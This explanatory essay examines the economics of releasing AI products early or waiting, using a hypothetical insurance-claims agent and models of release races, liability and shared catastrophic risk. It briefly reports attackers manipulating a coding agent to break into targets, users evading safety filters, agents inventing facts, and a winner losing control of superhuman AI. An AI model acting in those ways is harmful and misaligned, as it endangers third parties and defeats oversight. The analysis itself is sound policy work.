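# Releasing AI products early or waiting: competitive pressure, first-mover advantage and the risk of being unprepared

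## The choice between releasing now and waiting

Companies that develop AI products must decide when to release, or "deploy", them to people outside the firm, whether to a few customers or to everyone. A firm that releases early may take a market before its competitors enter. It may also sell a product with faults it has not yet found, and those faults may harm people who never bought it as well as customers.

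An imaginary firm has a working AI agent, a program that uses an AI model to carry out a task of many steps by itself. The agent contests refused insurance claims for households. It reads the policy and the refusal letter, gathers documents, writes the appeal and follows up with the insurer until it answers. The firm would be entering a greenfield market, one that no company yet serves, so it would have no incumbent to displace. The agent does well in the firm's own tests, which cover a few hundred old claims.

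Before any release, the firm could let only its employees use the agent, on their own claims. This costs little but may miss problems, because employees forgive mistakes and probably hold much the same policy. In a staged release, the firm would start with a trial of two hundred households and add more each time the agent passed a set of checks. It could also open the service to everybody, or delay and keep testing. Delay loses sales and perhaps the market, but it also brings what economists call the value of waiting, which is what a firm gains by putting off a decision until it has learned more.

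How much a firm learns by waiting depends on how much it can learn without customers. Testing an insurance claims agent on old claims, for example, doesn't show how it would handle an insurer's replies. The need to learn from real use is the argument for iterative deployment, the policy of releasing successive versions early so that the firm and society can learn from each one. This argument supports a small release better than a large one, because a release to two hundred households would expose many of the same common faults as a release to two hundred thousand, while harming far fewer people.

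The firm could take its time if nobody else could build the agent, but the tools that made it easy to build are on sale to everyone. *AI and the Economy* (2026) describes AI as both raising and lowering barriers to entry, since developing advanced systems takes very large fixed spending while small businesses can rent powerful AI through the cloud. The firm therefore has to guess how many others are working on the same idea. It may enter early to take the market before a rival does (preemption), or simply because it expects a rival to release early (fear of missing out). When every firm reasons this way, the result may be a race to the bottom, in which all release early although all would have earned more if all had waited.

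### What being first could be worth

First-mover advantage is the extra market share or profit that a firm keeps because it entered a market before its rivals. A lone seller has all the customers, so the advantage includes only the extra share or profit that remains after rivals enter.

User data is the source of first-mover advantage that writers on AI strategy discuss most. A firm improves its product using records of how customers use it, and the better product draws more customers. The claims agent would produce unusually good records because every appeal is either granted or denied, and a firm with ten thousand outcomes can work out which arguments persuade which insurer. *AI is the Strategy* (2025) adds that a rival cannot simply copy an agent that has adapted to its surroundings, because the rival would also need the same flow of data and the same setting. This reasoning explains how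 the feedback loop should work but does not measure its strength.

*The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) models the loop mathematically. A firm's stock of useful data, D, grows in proportion to Q, the amount of text its model processes for customers, and loses value as users' questions change. In the simplest form, the change in D over a period is ηQ − μD, where η is the rate at which the firm turns usage into good training material and μ is the rate at which old data goes stale. At constant usage, the stock levels off at ηQ/μ. If a rival enters and attracts equal usage, the gap between the two stocks shrinks by the fraction μ each period. With μ at one half per year, three quarters of the head start is gone after two years. The early firm stays ahead only if its extra data attracts extra usage faster than the data goes stale. In the model, several firms share the market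 unless this feedback exceeds a certain strength, in which case one firm takes the whole market. An insurer's rules probably change slowly, which would favour the claims agent, while the questions people ask a general chatbot change faster.

A second possible source is switching costs, meaning what a customer loses by moving to a rival. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) argues that people who leave an assistant after years of use lose its memory of them and must teach a new one their preferences from scratch. The paper presents this as a proposition to be tested, and predicts a weaker effect where users have the right to take their data with them. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), a note for investors, makes a similar case for business customers of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. PitchBook estimates that a lead on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI models, has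 a half-life of six to 12 months, but argues that customers have built Claude Code so deeply into their systems for testing and shipping software that a better rival model would not displace it.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), by contrast, argues that AI agents can increasingly handle the chores of switching providers, such as moving data and testing new connections, from start to finish because these chores have clear criteria of success. Coordination remains hard to automate, as when a user stays on a platform because everyone else is there. By that reasoning, the claims firm has little to keep its customers from leaving, because a household that contests one refusal every few years has no history worth moving and no colleagues on the service.

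Habit might still keep users with the first AI product they try. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) surveyed 139 ChatGPT users. The 100 who had started with ChatGPT had an average satisfaction of 4.16, against 2.82 for the 39 who had tried something else first. The survey cannot show whether this gap reflects loyalty to the first product or arises because people who started with ChatGPT and disliked it had already left, and so were missing from the sample.

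A company with a capable model also gains an internal tool that it can use to build the next one. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the prospectus Anthropic filed in October 2026 ahead of its stock-market listing, concludes that using models this way is the company's core business plan, and that Anthropic tells investors it will lose to its rivals if the plan fails. A firm can get this benefit without selling anything, so it is a reason to build early. It favours early release only to the extent that sales bring in money and data for developing the next model.

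Releasing early also makes it easier to raise capital and hire, because a product on the market gives investors revenue to examine and engineers a reason to join. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* lists skills, data and computing power among the inputs that a few firms hold, and reputation among the factors that strengthen the leading model makers. But the money also creates pressure to keep improving. According to *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026), Anthropic and OpenAI had to keep offering better models to justify their valuations as they prepared to sell shares to the public. The lead may also be brief, since the OECD finds that a model maker typically stays at the frontier of quality and price for only a few months.

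### Three kinds of unpreparedness

A firm is unprepared when it releases a product before it understands the product, before it can handle the product's failures, or before users and institutions can cope. A firm can solve one of these problems and still have the others.

Suppose the claims agent invents a medical detail whenever a patient's records are thin, but the few hundred test cases happened to have full records. The firm would then be selling a product it does not understand. Anthropic describes the same problem on a larger scale. It tells investors that new models could develop too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them adequately, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that the company also says it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release, and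 cannot guarantee that it will spot every capability it ought to restrict. Lawyers try to list every possible risk in a prospectus, so the admission is weak evidence of how likely the failure is, but it does show that the company regards its understanding of its models as incomplete at release.

A firm may also understand a fault exactly but be unable to deal with it. If the agent misses one filing deadline in a thousand, that will probably never happen among two hundred households, and if it does, an employee can telephone the insurer. Among two hundred thousand, it happens to two hundred households, and the firm has nobody to make the calls. Anthropic similarly worries that users will get around its automatic filters and monitoring, or that these safeguards will go out of date or someone will disable them by accident. According to NDTV Profit, the filing gives an example from September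 2025, when Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group manipulating Claude Code to try to break into roughly 30 targets, succeeding in a few cases.

Even if the agent made no mistakes and the firm were well staffed, the people and institutions around the product would still be unprepared. Insurers' appeals offices would receive ten times the usual post, and everyone would wait longer, including people who wrote their own letters. Customers would stop reading what was sent in their name. The OECD makes a milder point, that the wide productivity gains people expect from AI need organisational change and investment in skills, both of which may come slowly. Mills goes further, reporting that with thousands of partly autonomous agents at work, reviewing what they do in real time becomes extremely difficult.

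Delay helps with some kinds of preparation more than others. More months of testing improve the firm's understanding of the product, and more hiring improves its response to failures. But an appeals office does not prepare for a product it has never heard of, so it gains nothing if the firm waits in silence. A small release that the firm announces in advance would help the office more.

### Who pays, and what remains after a withdrawal

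A firm weighs the dangers of early release by what they would cost it. Suppose releasing early is worth $10 million to the firm and causes $30 million of expected harm, and the firm will pay for a fifth of that harm through refunds, lawsuits and lost business. The firm gains $4 million, but everyone together, including the firm, loses $20 million, leaving aside what customers gain.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains why the firm's share may be small. Harms from AI can be diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and many fall on third parties. When someone uses an AI system to make intimate images of a person without consent, the victim suffers harm that the developer does not. Similarly, no one waiting in the longer queue at the appeals office could show which company made it longer. A careless firm's accident can also harm careful competitors. Anthropic warns investors that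 a serious incident at any leading AI developer could bring public backlash and sweeping regulation on the whole industry (quoted in Boston 25 News, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*).

Competition does not always cut spending on safety. Its effect seems to depend on who notices a failure and how soon. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) observes that safety is often hard to tell apart from quality. Customers avoid an agent that loses their appeals, so strong competition should make firms more careful about many kinds of accident. The same paper argues that AI companies neglect research into rare catastrophes, where this pressure from customers is weak. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that firms which invest heavily in reducing risk may fall behind faster competitors.

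A firm that finds it has released a product too early can usually withdraw it. It can switch off the claims agent in an afternoon, but it cannot reopen an appeal whose deadline has passed or recall leaked medical records, and the insurers that bought software to fend off automated appeals will go on using it. Developers of open-weight models cannot switch off every copy, because they publish the weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, and anyone can then run the model on their own machines. A fault can also persist after the model that had it is gone. CBS News reports Anthropic's warning that models that help to build their successors could pass on flaws that are difficult to detect or repair.

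### The market in late 2026

AI companies release models frequently, though the counts differ in what they include. Ten leading Chinese AI companies launched 16 models in September 2026, according to a count by the newspaper Nikkei, reported by NDTV. Nikkei counted only newly developed models, including image and voice models, and left out products adapted from other companies' work, as UDN's *不聽美企喊放慢？* explains. NDTV counted at least 10 to 12 releases by the big American developers that month, but it included variants and updates, so the two figures do not show which country is faster. According to the tracking site BenchLM, cited by UDN, eight Chinese companies released two language models in the first quarter of 2026, 17 in the second and 20 in the third, while American companies released 59 over the same nine months. Chinese companies keep up this pace although they must file public-facing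 models with regulators before launch. According to Qian, in *China's AI Landscape*, the filings track families of models and mostly omit new versions.

Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle have committed to more than $3 trillion of spending in future years, about $1.3 trillion in leases and $1.9 trillion in other purchases, according to a Bloomberg count cited in ITHome's *AI 基建掀起军备竞赛*. Some of the contracts run for decades, and part of the money goes to things other than data centres. Morgan Stanley reaches a similar sum for seven companies, counting only commitments that do not appear on their balance sheets, according to Axios' *Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger than you think* (2026). The two lists overlap, so adding the totals would count some commitments twice. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that Anthropic alone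 has agreed to pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month for computing power once all of it is available. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, or about $2.7 billion a month. It has $131 billion in hand by Mowshowitz's account, so it is in no immediate trouble. But its costs are largely fixed and its income depends on how much customers use its models, so a slow year would weaken its finances.

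This pressure most directly affects the frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, because their customers can switch to competitors. On OpenRouter, a platform where software developers choose freely among models, Chinese models received about 48% of requests in one week of October 2026, against 40.3% for OpenAI, Google and Anthropic combined, according to The Dong-Ilbo's *Chinese AI firms challenge U.S. rivals on price* (2026). OpenRouter is only one platform and probably attracts people who compare prices, but the price difference is large. Business Standard's *China's AI advance creates 'death zone' for rival US model makers* cites a test in which the same complex job cost $0.03 with a DeepSeek model and $3.15 with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. A lab whose models are neither the cheapest nor the best has to cut its prices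 or spend heavily on a better model.

The claims firm, by contrast, rents its model from a lab, so it benefits when models get cheaper. Its danger is dependence on that lab. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) analyses this danger in a two-period economic model. A supplier that also sells its own product to the same customers first gives other firms good access, so that they build on its system. Once they have, it lowers the quality of their service until they are just indifferent between staying and leaving. If a firm could earn 10 with another supplier and moving would cost it 4, its current supplier can lower the quality of its service until it earns 6. A firm that foresees this may never enter. Reaching households first would do little to protect the claims firm if its supplier opened its own claims service.

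A business that only buys AI has more reason to wait. An insurer that wants an agent to answer appeals can buy a better one next year, probably for less. The OECD's quality-adjusted index of language-model prices fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026. The insurer may save less than that on the whole job, since agents process far more text per task than chatbots do. The risk of waiting is that a competitor will cut costs first.

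## Models of when a firm releases a risky product

Economists have built small mathematical models of the choice between releasing a product now and waiting. These models can show what would make early release profitable and how much each condition matters, but not how often firms release too early. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models the choice for one firm and then for two competitors.

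### A single firm

The firm has a finished product and two periods in which to sell it. The product is unsafe with probability λ. A safe product earns a profit of 1 in each period, so all other sums are multiples of that profit. An unsafe product always causes a disaster in its first period of sale. The firm then pays a liability of L and withdraws the product, which prevents further harm. δ is the weight on second-period money, and δ = 1 means that both periods count equally.

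A firm that releases immediately expects a payoff of (1 − λ) − λL in the first period and δ(1 − λ) in the second, when it sells the product only if it has proved safe. If the firm instead spends the first period testing, the test detects an unsafe product with probability β and never rejects a safe one. The firm then expects δ[(1 − λ) − λ(1 − β)L], where the last term is the expected loss from unsafe products that pass the test.

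Suppose a product has a one in five chance of being unsafe (λ = 0.2), the liability is five periods' profit (L = 5), the test is perfect (β = 1) and δ = 1. Releasing now earns an expected 0.8 − 1.0 + 0.8 = 0.6, while testing first earns 0.8. The firm waits because this avoids an expected loss of 0.2 in the first period.

This holds only if the test is fairly good. At β = 0.8 both choices earn 0.6, so a test that misses more than one unsafe product in five isn't worth the delay. With β at exactly 0.8, the firm releases at once if λ is below 0.2, tests first if λ is between 0.2 and 0.5, and never releases if λ is above 0.5. In general, the lower limit is 1/(1 + [1 − δ(1 − β)]L) and the upper limit is 1/(1 + (1 − β)L).

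If β is below δ/(1 + δ), which is one half here, the test is too weak to affect the decision. The firm then releases at once if λ is below (1 + δ)/(1 + δ + L), which is 2/7 here, and never releases otherwise. When λ is between 1/6 and 2/7, a firm with such a weak test releases the product even though it expects to lose money in the first period, because selling it is the only good way to find out whether it is safe.

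### Adding a rival

Adding a second firm with a similar product introduces two more parameters. If one firm releases early and the other follows, the early firm keeps a share k of the second-period market, where k is more than half. The correlation ρ measures how far the two products share their risks, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (both safe or both unsafe). AI products may well have a high ρ, since companies build them on the same few underlying models. For example, two insurance claims agents that use the same lab's model would probably produce the same false medical details.

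With λ = 0.2 and ρ = 0.5, both products are safe with probability 0.72 and both unsafe with probability 0.12. Each firm has a 0.08 chance of being the only one with a safe product. This example keeps L = 5, δ = 1 and the perfect test, and sets k = 0.8.

If both firms wait, each gets half the market when both products are safe and all of it when only its own is, for an expected payoff of 0.36 + 0.08 = 0.44. If both release in the first period, each still earns 0.44 in the second, but they split the expected first-period loss of 0.2, so each ends with 0.34. A firm that releases alone bears the whole loss of 0.2 and then earns 0.8 × 0.72 + 0.08 = 0.656, for a total of 0.456. Its late rival gets 0.2 × 0.72 + 0.08 = 0.224.

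Each firm now does better by releasing early whatever the other does. If the rival waits, releasing earns 0.456 instead of 0.44. If the rival releases, joining it earns 0.34 instead of 0.224. So both release, and each ends up 0.10 poorer than if both had waited. A smaller first-mover share changes the outcome:

| Share the early firm keeps (k) | Each, if both wait | Each, if both release | Lone early firm | Its late rival | Outcome |
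|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.456 | 0.224 | Both release |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.384 | 0.296 | Both release, or both wait |
| 0.6 | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.312 | 0.368 | Both wait |

Choi and colleagues distinguish two incentives to release. The preemption incentive is what a firm gains by releasing when its rival waits, and the fear of missing out is what it gains by releasing when its rival releases too. At k = 0.8 these are 0.016 and 0.116, both positive. At k = 0.7 the preemption incentive is negative but the fear of missing out is still positive, so each firm does whatever it expects the other to do. There are then two equilibria, or outcomes in which neither firm gains by changing its choice alone, and the worse one can occur simply because each firm expects it. At k = 0.6 waiting is best for both.

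In this example, fear of missing out can cause a race once k is above about 0.64, but a race is certain only above about 0.78. Sales records would be needed to check whether real pioneers keep that much of a market. At k = 0.7, exchanging believable promises to wait would be enough to prevent a race, because a firm that trusts its rival to wait has no reason to release early. At k = 0.8, each firm gains by breaking its promise, so the firms would need something that binds them. Several leading AI developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds little evidence on how well these work over the long term.

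Shared risks make the race worse because being early helps a firm most when its rival's product also turns out to be safe. If the rival's product fails, the firm gets the whole market even if it waited. With uncorrelated risks (ρ = 0) and k = 0.8, a firm that released early alone would earn 0.472, compared with 0.48 if it waited, so the race would no longer be inevitable.

The fear of missing out depends heavily on the assumption that two firms which release together split the liability. That is reasonable for an agent that loses appeals, since half the customers means half the lost appeals. It is less reasonable for a fault that does its full damage however few people use the product. If each maker of an unsafe product had to pay the full 5, releasing together would earn each firm −0.16. A firm that saw its rival release would then hold back and earn 0.224 instead, so only one firm would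 release early.

### Waiting for someone else to test the market

Competition can also make firms too slow. Suppose the products share all their risks (ρ = 1), so that each firm can learn everything about its own product from the other's release. Let λ be 0.25 and k be 0.6, with L = 5 and δ = 1 as before, and let the test catch only three in four unsafe products. If both firms release at once, each earns 0.125. If both wait and rely on their tests, each earns about 0.10. Both would therefore do better if they released together. But if only one releases early, it loses 0.05, while its rival learns from the release and earns 0.30, so neither firm goes first.

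Economists knew of this kind of standoff before AI, and *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) recounts the earlier work on research races. A firm facing an uncertain investment that it cannot undo is normally advised to delay, but delay is less valuable when a rival might get there first. If the technology is uncertain enough, the reasons to wait can outweigh the fear of losing, even in a winner-takes-all race. Weeds (2002) called the result a "sleeping patent" and compared it to a marathon in which the runners pace one another and nobody wants to start the sprint.

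Choi and colleagues work out which failure to expect when L and δ are both 1 and the product is so risky that a single period's sales would lose money, which here means λ above one half. As λ rises from there, the typical failure changes from a race to too little early release. Above about 0.73, the product is so dangerous that no firm releases it early, which is also what the firms would have agreed to do. A larger first-mover share can turn too little release into a race, but only when λ is below two thirds. Better testing can make either failure more or less common, because in most cases both are most common when tests are moderately accurate.

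So competition makes firms release early when pioneers keep a large share and firms can learn most of what they need by testing. It can make them wait when tests are poor and a rival's launch is informative. The claims agent from the previous section could fit either case. Old claims are a weak test of how insurers will reply, and a firm could learn a lot from a competitor's first thousand appeals, provided that the competitor's failures became public, as they always do in the model.

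### Making the firm pay

Choi and colleagues show that making a single firm pay for all the harm it causes, rather than part of it, would make it too cautious, because it receives only part of the benefit. Let D be the whole harm to society from an unsafe product, including what the firm pays, and C the benefit that consumers get from a safe one, on top of the firm's profit of 1. Society gains 1 + C from a safe product and loses D from an unsafe one, while the firm gains 1 or loses its liability, L. The two make the same choice when the ratio of gain to loss is the same for both, which gives L = D/(1 + C). If consumers gain as much as the firm does (C = 1) and the harm is 10, the right liability is 5, because the firm receives half the benefit.

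Under this rule, the claims firm, which expected to pay for a fifth of the harm it caused, would have the right incentive only if its customers gained four times as much as it earned. That could happen with a service that gets refused medical bills paid, but it would be a coincidence.

The rule corrects a single firm's incentives but doesn't remove the race between two firms. The example with k = 0.8 already uses the liability the rule sets for a harm of 10 and C = 1. Both firms still release, and society, including the firms, gains 1.36 instead of the 1.76 it would gain if both waited. Raising L to about 6.2 would make waiting the best choice for both, but a firm with no rival would then test some products that would benefit society more if released at once. Choi and colleagues therefore suggest keeping liability at the level the rule sets and weakening the race in other ways. Public support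 for open-weight models would reduce first-mover advantage, and giving academic researchers more computing power and data would make products less alike. They concede that governments may have little control over either first-mover advantage or product similarity, in which case they see a reason for direct regulation such as the EU's AI Act.

Another weakness of liability is that its effect depends on the firm's own estimate of the risk. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) assume that developers are more optimistic about their products than the rest of society and that a regulator cannot observe how optimistic they are. In the single-firm example, a firm that puts the risk at 0.1 when it is really 0.2 expects 1.3 from releasing now and 0.9 from testing, even with a liability of 5. Only a liability above 9 would stop it from releasing now, and the regulator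 cannot know that. Guerreiro and colleagues conclude that taxes on harm generally fail in this situation. They propose a two-stage rule in which the regulator first decides whether a product needs a trial on a limited number of users, then uses the results to approve or withdraw it. The regulator doesn't have to guess what the developer believes, but it does need a good estimate of the risk of its own.

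### Learning about harms over time

In Choi and colleagues' model, a firm learns the truth about its product within one period. Other economists have asked how fast to spread a technology when people learn about its harms slowly. They start from the value of waiting, which can justify delaying even a project that looks profitable today if its cost can't be recovered.

*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) applies this reasoning to businesses that buy AI. A business can deploy now, spending a lot of money it can't recover on a system built around today's models. It can run a pilot, which costs little and shows it how AI works in its own organisation, or it can wait, which costs nothing but doesn't provide that knowledge. Greater uncertainty can favour piloting as well as waiting. The paper also repeats an old caution that delay is valuable only if the business will still have a real choice later.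 An insurer buying software will probably have that choice, but a firm that expects a rival to take its market can be less sure of it.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model a planner who decides for a whole economy. Each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have a disastrous use, and if it does, some sectors will be unable to switch back. Each year without a disaster, even if nobody uses the technology, makes it less likely that one will ever come.

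Their main result is that adoption should be gradual, starting in the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage and speeding up as confidence grows. In their numerical example, there is initially a 20% chance that a disaster is coming, and it would take 20 years on average to arrive. Under their updating rule, that chance falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and about 3% after 40. If a disaster happens, each sector that has switched has an even chance of being stuck with the new technology, with damage of between one and five times its output. If the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, against 2% for the old, the economy should take about 40 years to adopt it fully. If it grows by 3.8%, full adoption should take almost 60 years.

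Acemoglu and Lensman give two reasons why a better technology should spread more slowly. First, they assume that damage grows with the technology's power, so a faster-growing technology does more harm if it goes wrong. Second, when the future is going to be very rich, a few years' delay matters little by comparison. This reason depends on their 4% discount rate, the rate at which the planner marks down future income. A permanent loss that grows with the technology counts for 500 times its first year's value at 3.8% growth, but only about 71 times at 2.6%. The figure of 60 years therefore depends heavily on how close 3.8 is to 4, and it would be a mistake to read it as a forecast. Faster growth is instead a reason to adopt sooner in sectors where the damage would be smaller than the technology's output.

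In this model, unregulated firms adopt too fast because they consider only the damage they will suffer. They may also adopt in the wrong order. Acemoglu and Lensman cite AI-made disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms. A uniform tax on using the technology would slow adoption without changing its order, so they suggest barring the most dangerous sectors from using it until the risk has fallen.

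The case for delay rests on the assumption that time alone is enough to reveal harm. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) instead assumes that people discover a harm only by using the technology. In his two-period model, the chance of discovery equals the share of the economy that has adopted the technology. He contrasts this "learning by doing" with "lab learning", which needs no adoption.

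Suppose a technology brings a benefit of 1 in each of two equally weighted periods, but has a 35% chance of being harmful, in which case it also does damage of 3 in each period. Using it for one period has an expected value of 1 − 1.05 = −0.05, so a planner who could learn nothing would not adopt it. But if the planner can reverse adoption, full use in the first period reveals whether the technology is harmful, and there is a 65% chance of a second period worth 1. The total expected value is −0.05 + 0.65 = 0.60. Waiting one period for laboratory tests that catch half of all harmful technologies would yield only 0.30. The planner should therefore adopt at once, mainly to learn whether the technology is harmful.

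If adoption is irreversible, full use is worth −0.10, since the planner cannot undo a bad result. Learning from use is worth at most 0.10, which the planner gets by adopting in about 46% of the economy. Delay is now the better choice, because learning in the laboratory is worth 0.30. Gans also finds that irreversibility brings optimists and pessimists closer together. If the chance of harm is 25%, a planner with no means of learning would adopt everywhere at once, while one who can learn by doing would start with three quarters of the economy.

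Acemoglu and Lensman accept that early adoption might teach people about misuse, but leave this for future work. So the two papers differ less in their logic than in their assumptions about where knowledge of AI's harms comes from. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, sides with Gans on learning by doing. Guerreiro and colleagues quote him as saying that the only way to deal with the risks properly is to "ship product and learn". Gans thinks laboratory work is well suited to studying harms that stay the same outside the laboratory, as with a drug, but poorly suited to studying harms that depend on how people respond, as with a social media algorithm.

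The value of a small trial also depends on how many users it takes to learn something. In Gans's model, a trial on 1% of the economy has a 1% chance of exposing a harm, which makes small trials nearly useless. Guerreiro and colleagues use a more flexible formula, in which a trial with n users succeeds with probability (n/κ)^α, where κ is the number of users needed to be certain of learning and α is less than 1. Suppose the claims firm would need 200,000 households to be certain. A trial of 200 households then has a 3% chance of revealing what the firm needs to know if α = 0.5, and a 50% chance if α = 0.1. A fault that affects one customer in ten is like the α = 0.1 case and a rare fault is like the α = 0.5 case, so the argument for staged release is much stronger for common faults than for rare ones.

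The choice of early users can matter as much as their number. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) analyses a lab whose new AI model is good at finding security holes in software. An attacker needs only to find a hole and write code that exploits it, while a defender has to find the hole, write a repair, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it. Releasing the model to both at once speeds up both, but the attacker still has fewer steps. Releasing it to defenders first gives them a head start, and in the paper's calculations this is the best option for both the defenders and the lab. Mozilla, for example, used Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser before the model's public release. However, the calculations rely on a panel of language models for estimates of what each side can do. They also include only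 one lab, which values the defenders' safety and whose loss from delay takes a fixed form, so they leave out the possibility that a competitor ends the head start early by releasing a similar model to everyone.

A firm that plans to learn before it moves on must also decide when to learn, because knowledge about one version of a product may not apply to the next. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) describes a developer's stock of safety knowledge, S, by the equation Ṡ = σ(F)y(s) − dḞS. The first term is what research adds, which may depend on F, the capability of current models. The second is what the developer loses as capability grows and old findings stop applying, at a rate set by d. If research is equally productive at every stage and knowledge keeps its value, the developer should pause early to learn. Delaying the pause is better only if stronger models make research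 more productive and the early findings would have stopped applying. Even then, the developer has less protection against the earlier risks. The claims firm faces a small version of this problem whenever its supplier replaces the model underneath its agent and some of last year's tests no longer apply.

### How the results depend on the assumptions

In Choi and colleagues' model, firms choose only when to release a product, whereas real firms also spend money on making it safer. The authors do relax the assumption that competition doesn't affect prices, and find that firms still race when profits are lower. In one of the cases they examine, the race happens under a wider range of conditions. Three other assumptions can change the answer, and the worked example shows by how much.

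With only two periods, δ stands for the whole future. The single firm's gain from waiting is always 0.2, because waiting spares it one bad period. The gain from preemption grows the longer the early firm keeps its extra share. If the second period counts three times as much as the first (δ = 3), even k = 0.6 produces a race. If the lead fades quickly, the effective δ is small and firms gain little from preemption. The OECD's finding that model makers stay at the frontier for only a few months suggests that leads do fade quickly. The two-period model also allows only one early release date. In the older models that Tan describes, firms can release at any moment, and each tries to release just before the other until leading is worth no more than following. Tan's own model adds a danger that affects every firm at once.

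The model assumes that a firm can fully withdraw an unsafe product. If it cannot and pays L in both periods, releasing now earns a single firm −0.4 instead of 0.6, and two firms that release together earn −0.2 each, so neither races. But if the firm withdraws the product and stops paying while the harm continues, as with leaked medical records, the firms' profits are the same as in the original model and they still race at k = 0.8. If the harm of 10 recurs in the second period, society's total then falls from a gain of 1.36 to a loss of 0.64.

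Finally, this model assumes that an unsafe product's fault always becomes apparent in its first period on the market. Many harms from AI would take longer to appear, and Guerreiro and colleagues allow for this by letting short-run harm differ from long-run harm. Suppose that only three in ten unsafe products have a fault that becomes apparent in the first period. A firm that started with λ = 0.2 and saw no fault in that period should lower its estimate of the risk to about 0.15. Another period of sales is profitable when the risk is below 1/6, so the firm keeps selling. Even if every firm updates its beliefs correctly in this way, seven in ten unsafe products stay on the market after the first period.

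## Models of a race whose dangers fall on every firm

In Choi and colleagues' model, an unsafe product costs its maker money and can leave the rival with the whole market. But a failure can also hurt careful competitors, as Anthropic warned its investors. Economists have studied the extreme case, in which a disaster at one AI company ruins all of them.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman started this line of work with *Racing to the Precipice* (a 2013 report, published as a journal article in 2016), which models teams that skimp on safety to build the first powerful AI. They found that adding teams or increasing the enmity between them can make a disaster more likely.

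### Why firms may race at an expected loss

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, an online essay from August 2026, describes the simplest model of such a race. Two developers decide whether to build a superhuman AI. If neither builds it, nothing happens. If both build it, each has an even chance of winning. Suppose winning is a gain of 10, losing is a loss of 10, and a catastrophe, in which the winner loses control of its AI, is a loss of 90 for each developer.

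If the chance of catastrophe is 5%, a developer that builds alone expects to gain 5 (0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 90). Each developer therefore builds regardless of what the other does, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. If the chance is 20%, a developer that builds alone expects to lose 10, so each prefers to hold back as long as the other does. But if the other builds, a developer expects to lose 18 by joining and 26 by staying out. The expected loss from a catastrophe is 18 either way, so it doesn't affect the choice, and the developer joins even though it expects the race to leave it worse off. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. In this game, believable promises are enough to prevent the race, as in Choi and colleagues' model when the early firm keeps 70% of the market. With these payoffs, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt when the chance of catastrophe passes 10%.

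The danger cancels out only if a second racer doesn't add to it. If joining raised the chance of catastrophe from 20% to 30%, it would mean a loss of 27, and staying out would be slightly better.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which makes a catastrophe less likely but slows the firm down. Tan also treats safety work as slowing firms down, and takes the closure of safety teams at major labs as a sign that they are limiting this delay, although a company may close a team for other reasons.

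When more firms share the same total resources, the industry spends a larger share of those resources on speed, and AGI, if it arrives, is more likely to end in catastrophe. A lone firm gains from speed only by earning its profits sooner, whereas a firm with rivals can also win the prize before they do. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find a critical market size above which firms keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value. Dziuda's explanation, in an account by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), is that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well try to win.

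Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the danger depends on whether the market is above or below the critical size. With few firms, extra resources may let each spend more on safety as well as speed, so a cap on computing power could increase the danger. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain. That would probably have drawbacks in a market like the one for claims agents, where competition usually helps customers.

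### How much of the race comes from the prize

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) separates two causes of racing. Labs compete for a commercial prize, and each lab ignores the danger its speed creates for other labs (the hazard externality).

In Gan's model, three labs pass through a "takeoff period", which begins with an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab uses 5% of its computing power for safety research and divides the rest between capability research and serving customers. More capability research gets a lab through this period sooner but leaves less time for safety knowledge to build up. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three. If no catastrophe occurs, each lab keeps its business and one also wins the prize, worth as much as the three businesses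 together. A year's lead multiplies a lab's odds of winning the prize against a rival by 2.5.

Suppose one of three labs considers waiting another month. The delay would lower its expected payoff by 0.25% because later profits are worth less, and by another 2.5% because its odds of winning would fall. Waiting alone would remove only a third of the danger that the same delay by all three labs would remove. The lab therefore accepts the month only if a month's delay by all three would cut the cumulative hazard, the sum of the monthly risks, by three times 2.75%, or about 0.083. A common rule that slowed all three labs equally would leave their odds of winning unchanged, so the month would be worth taking if it cut the hazard by just 0.0025.

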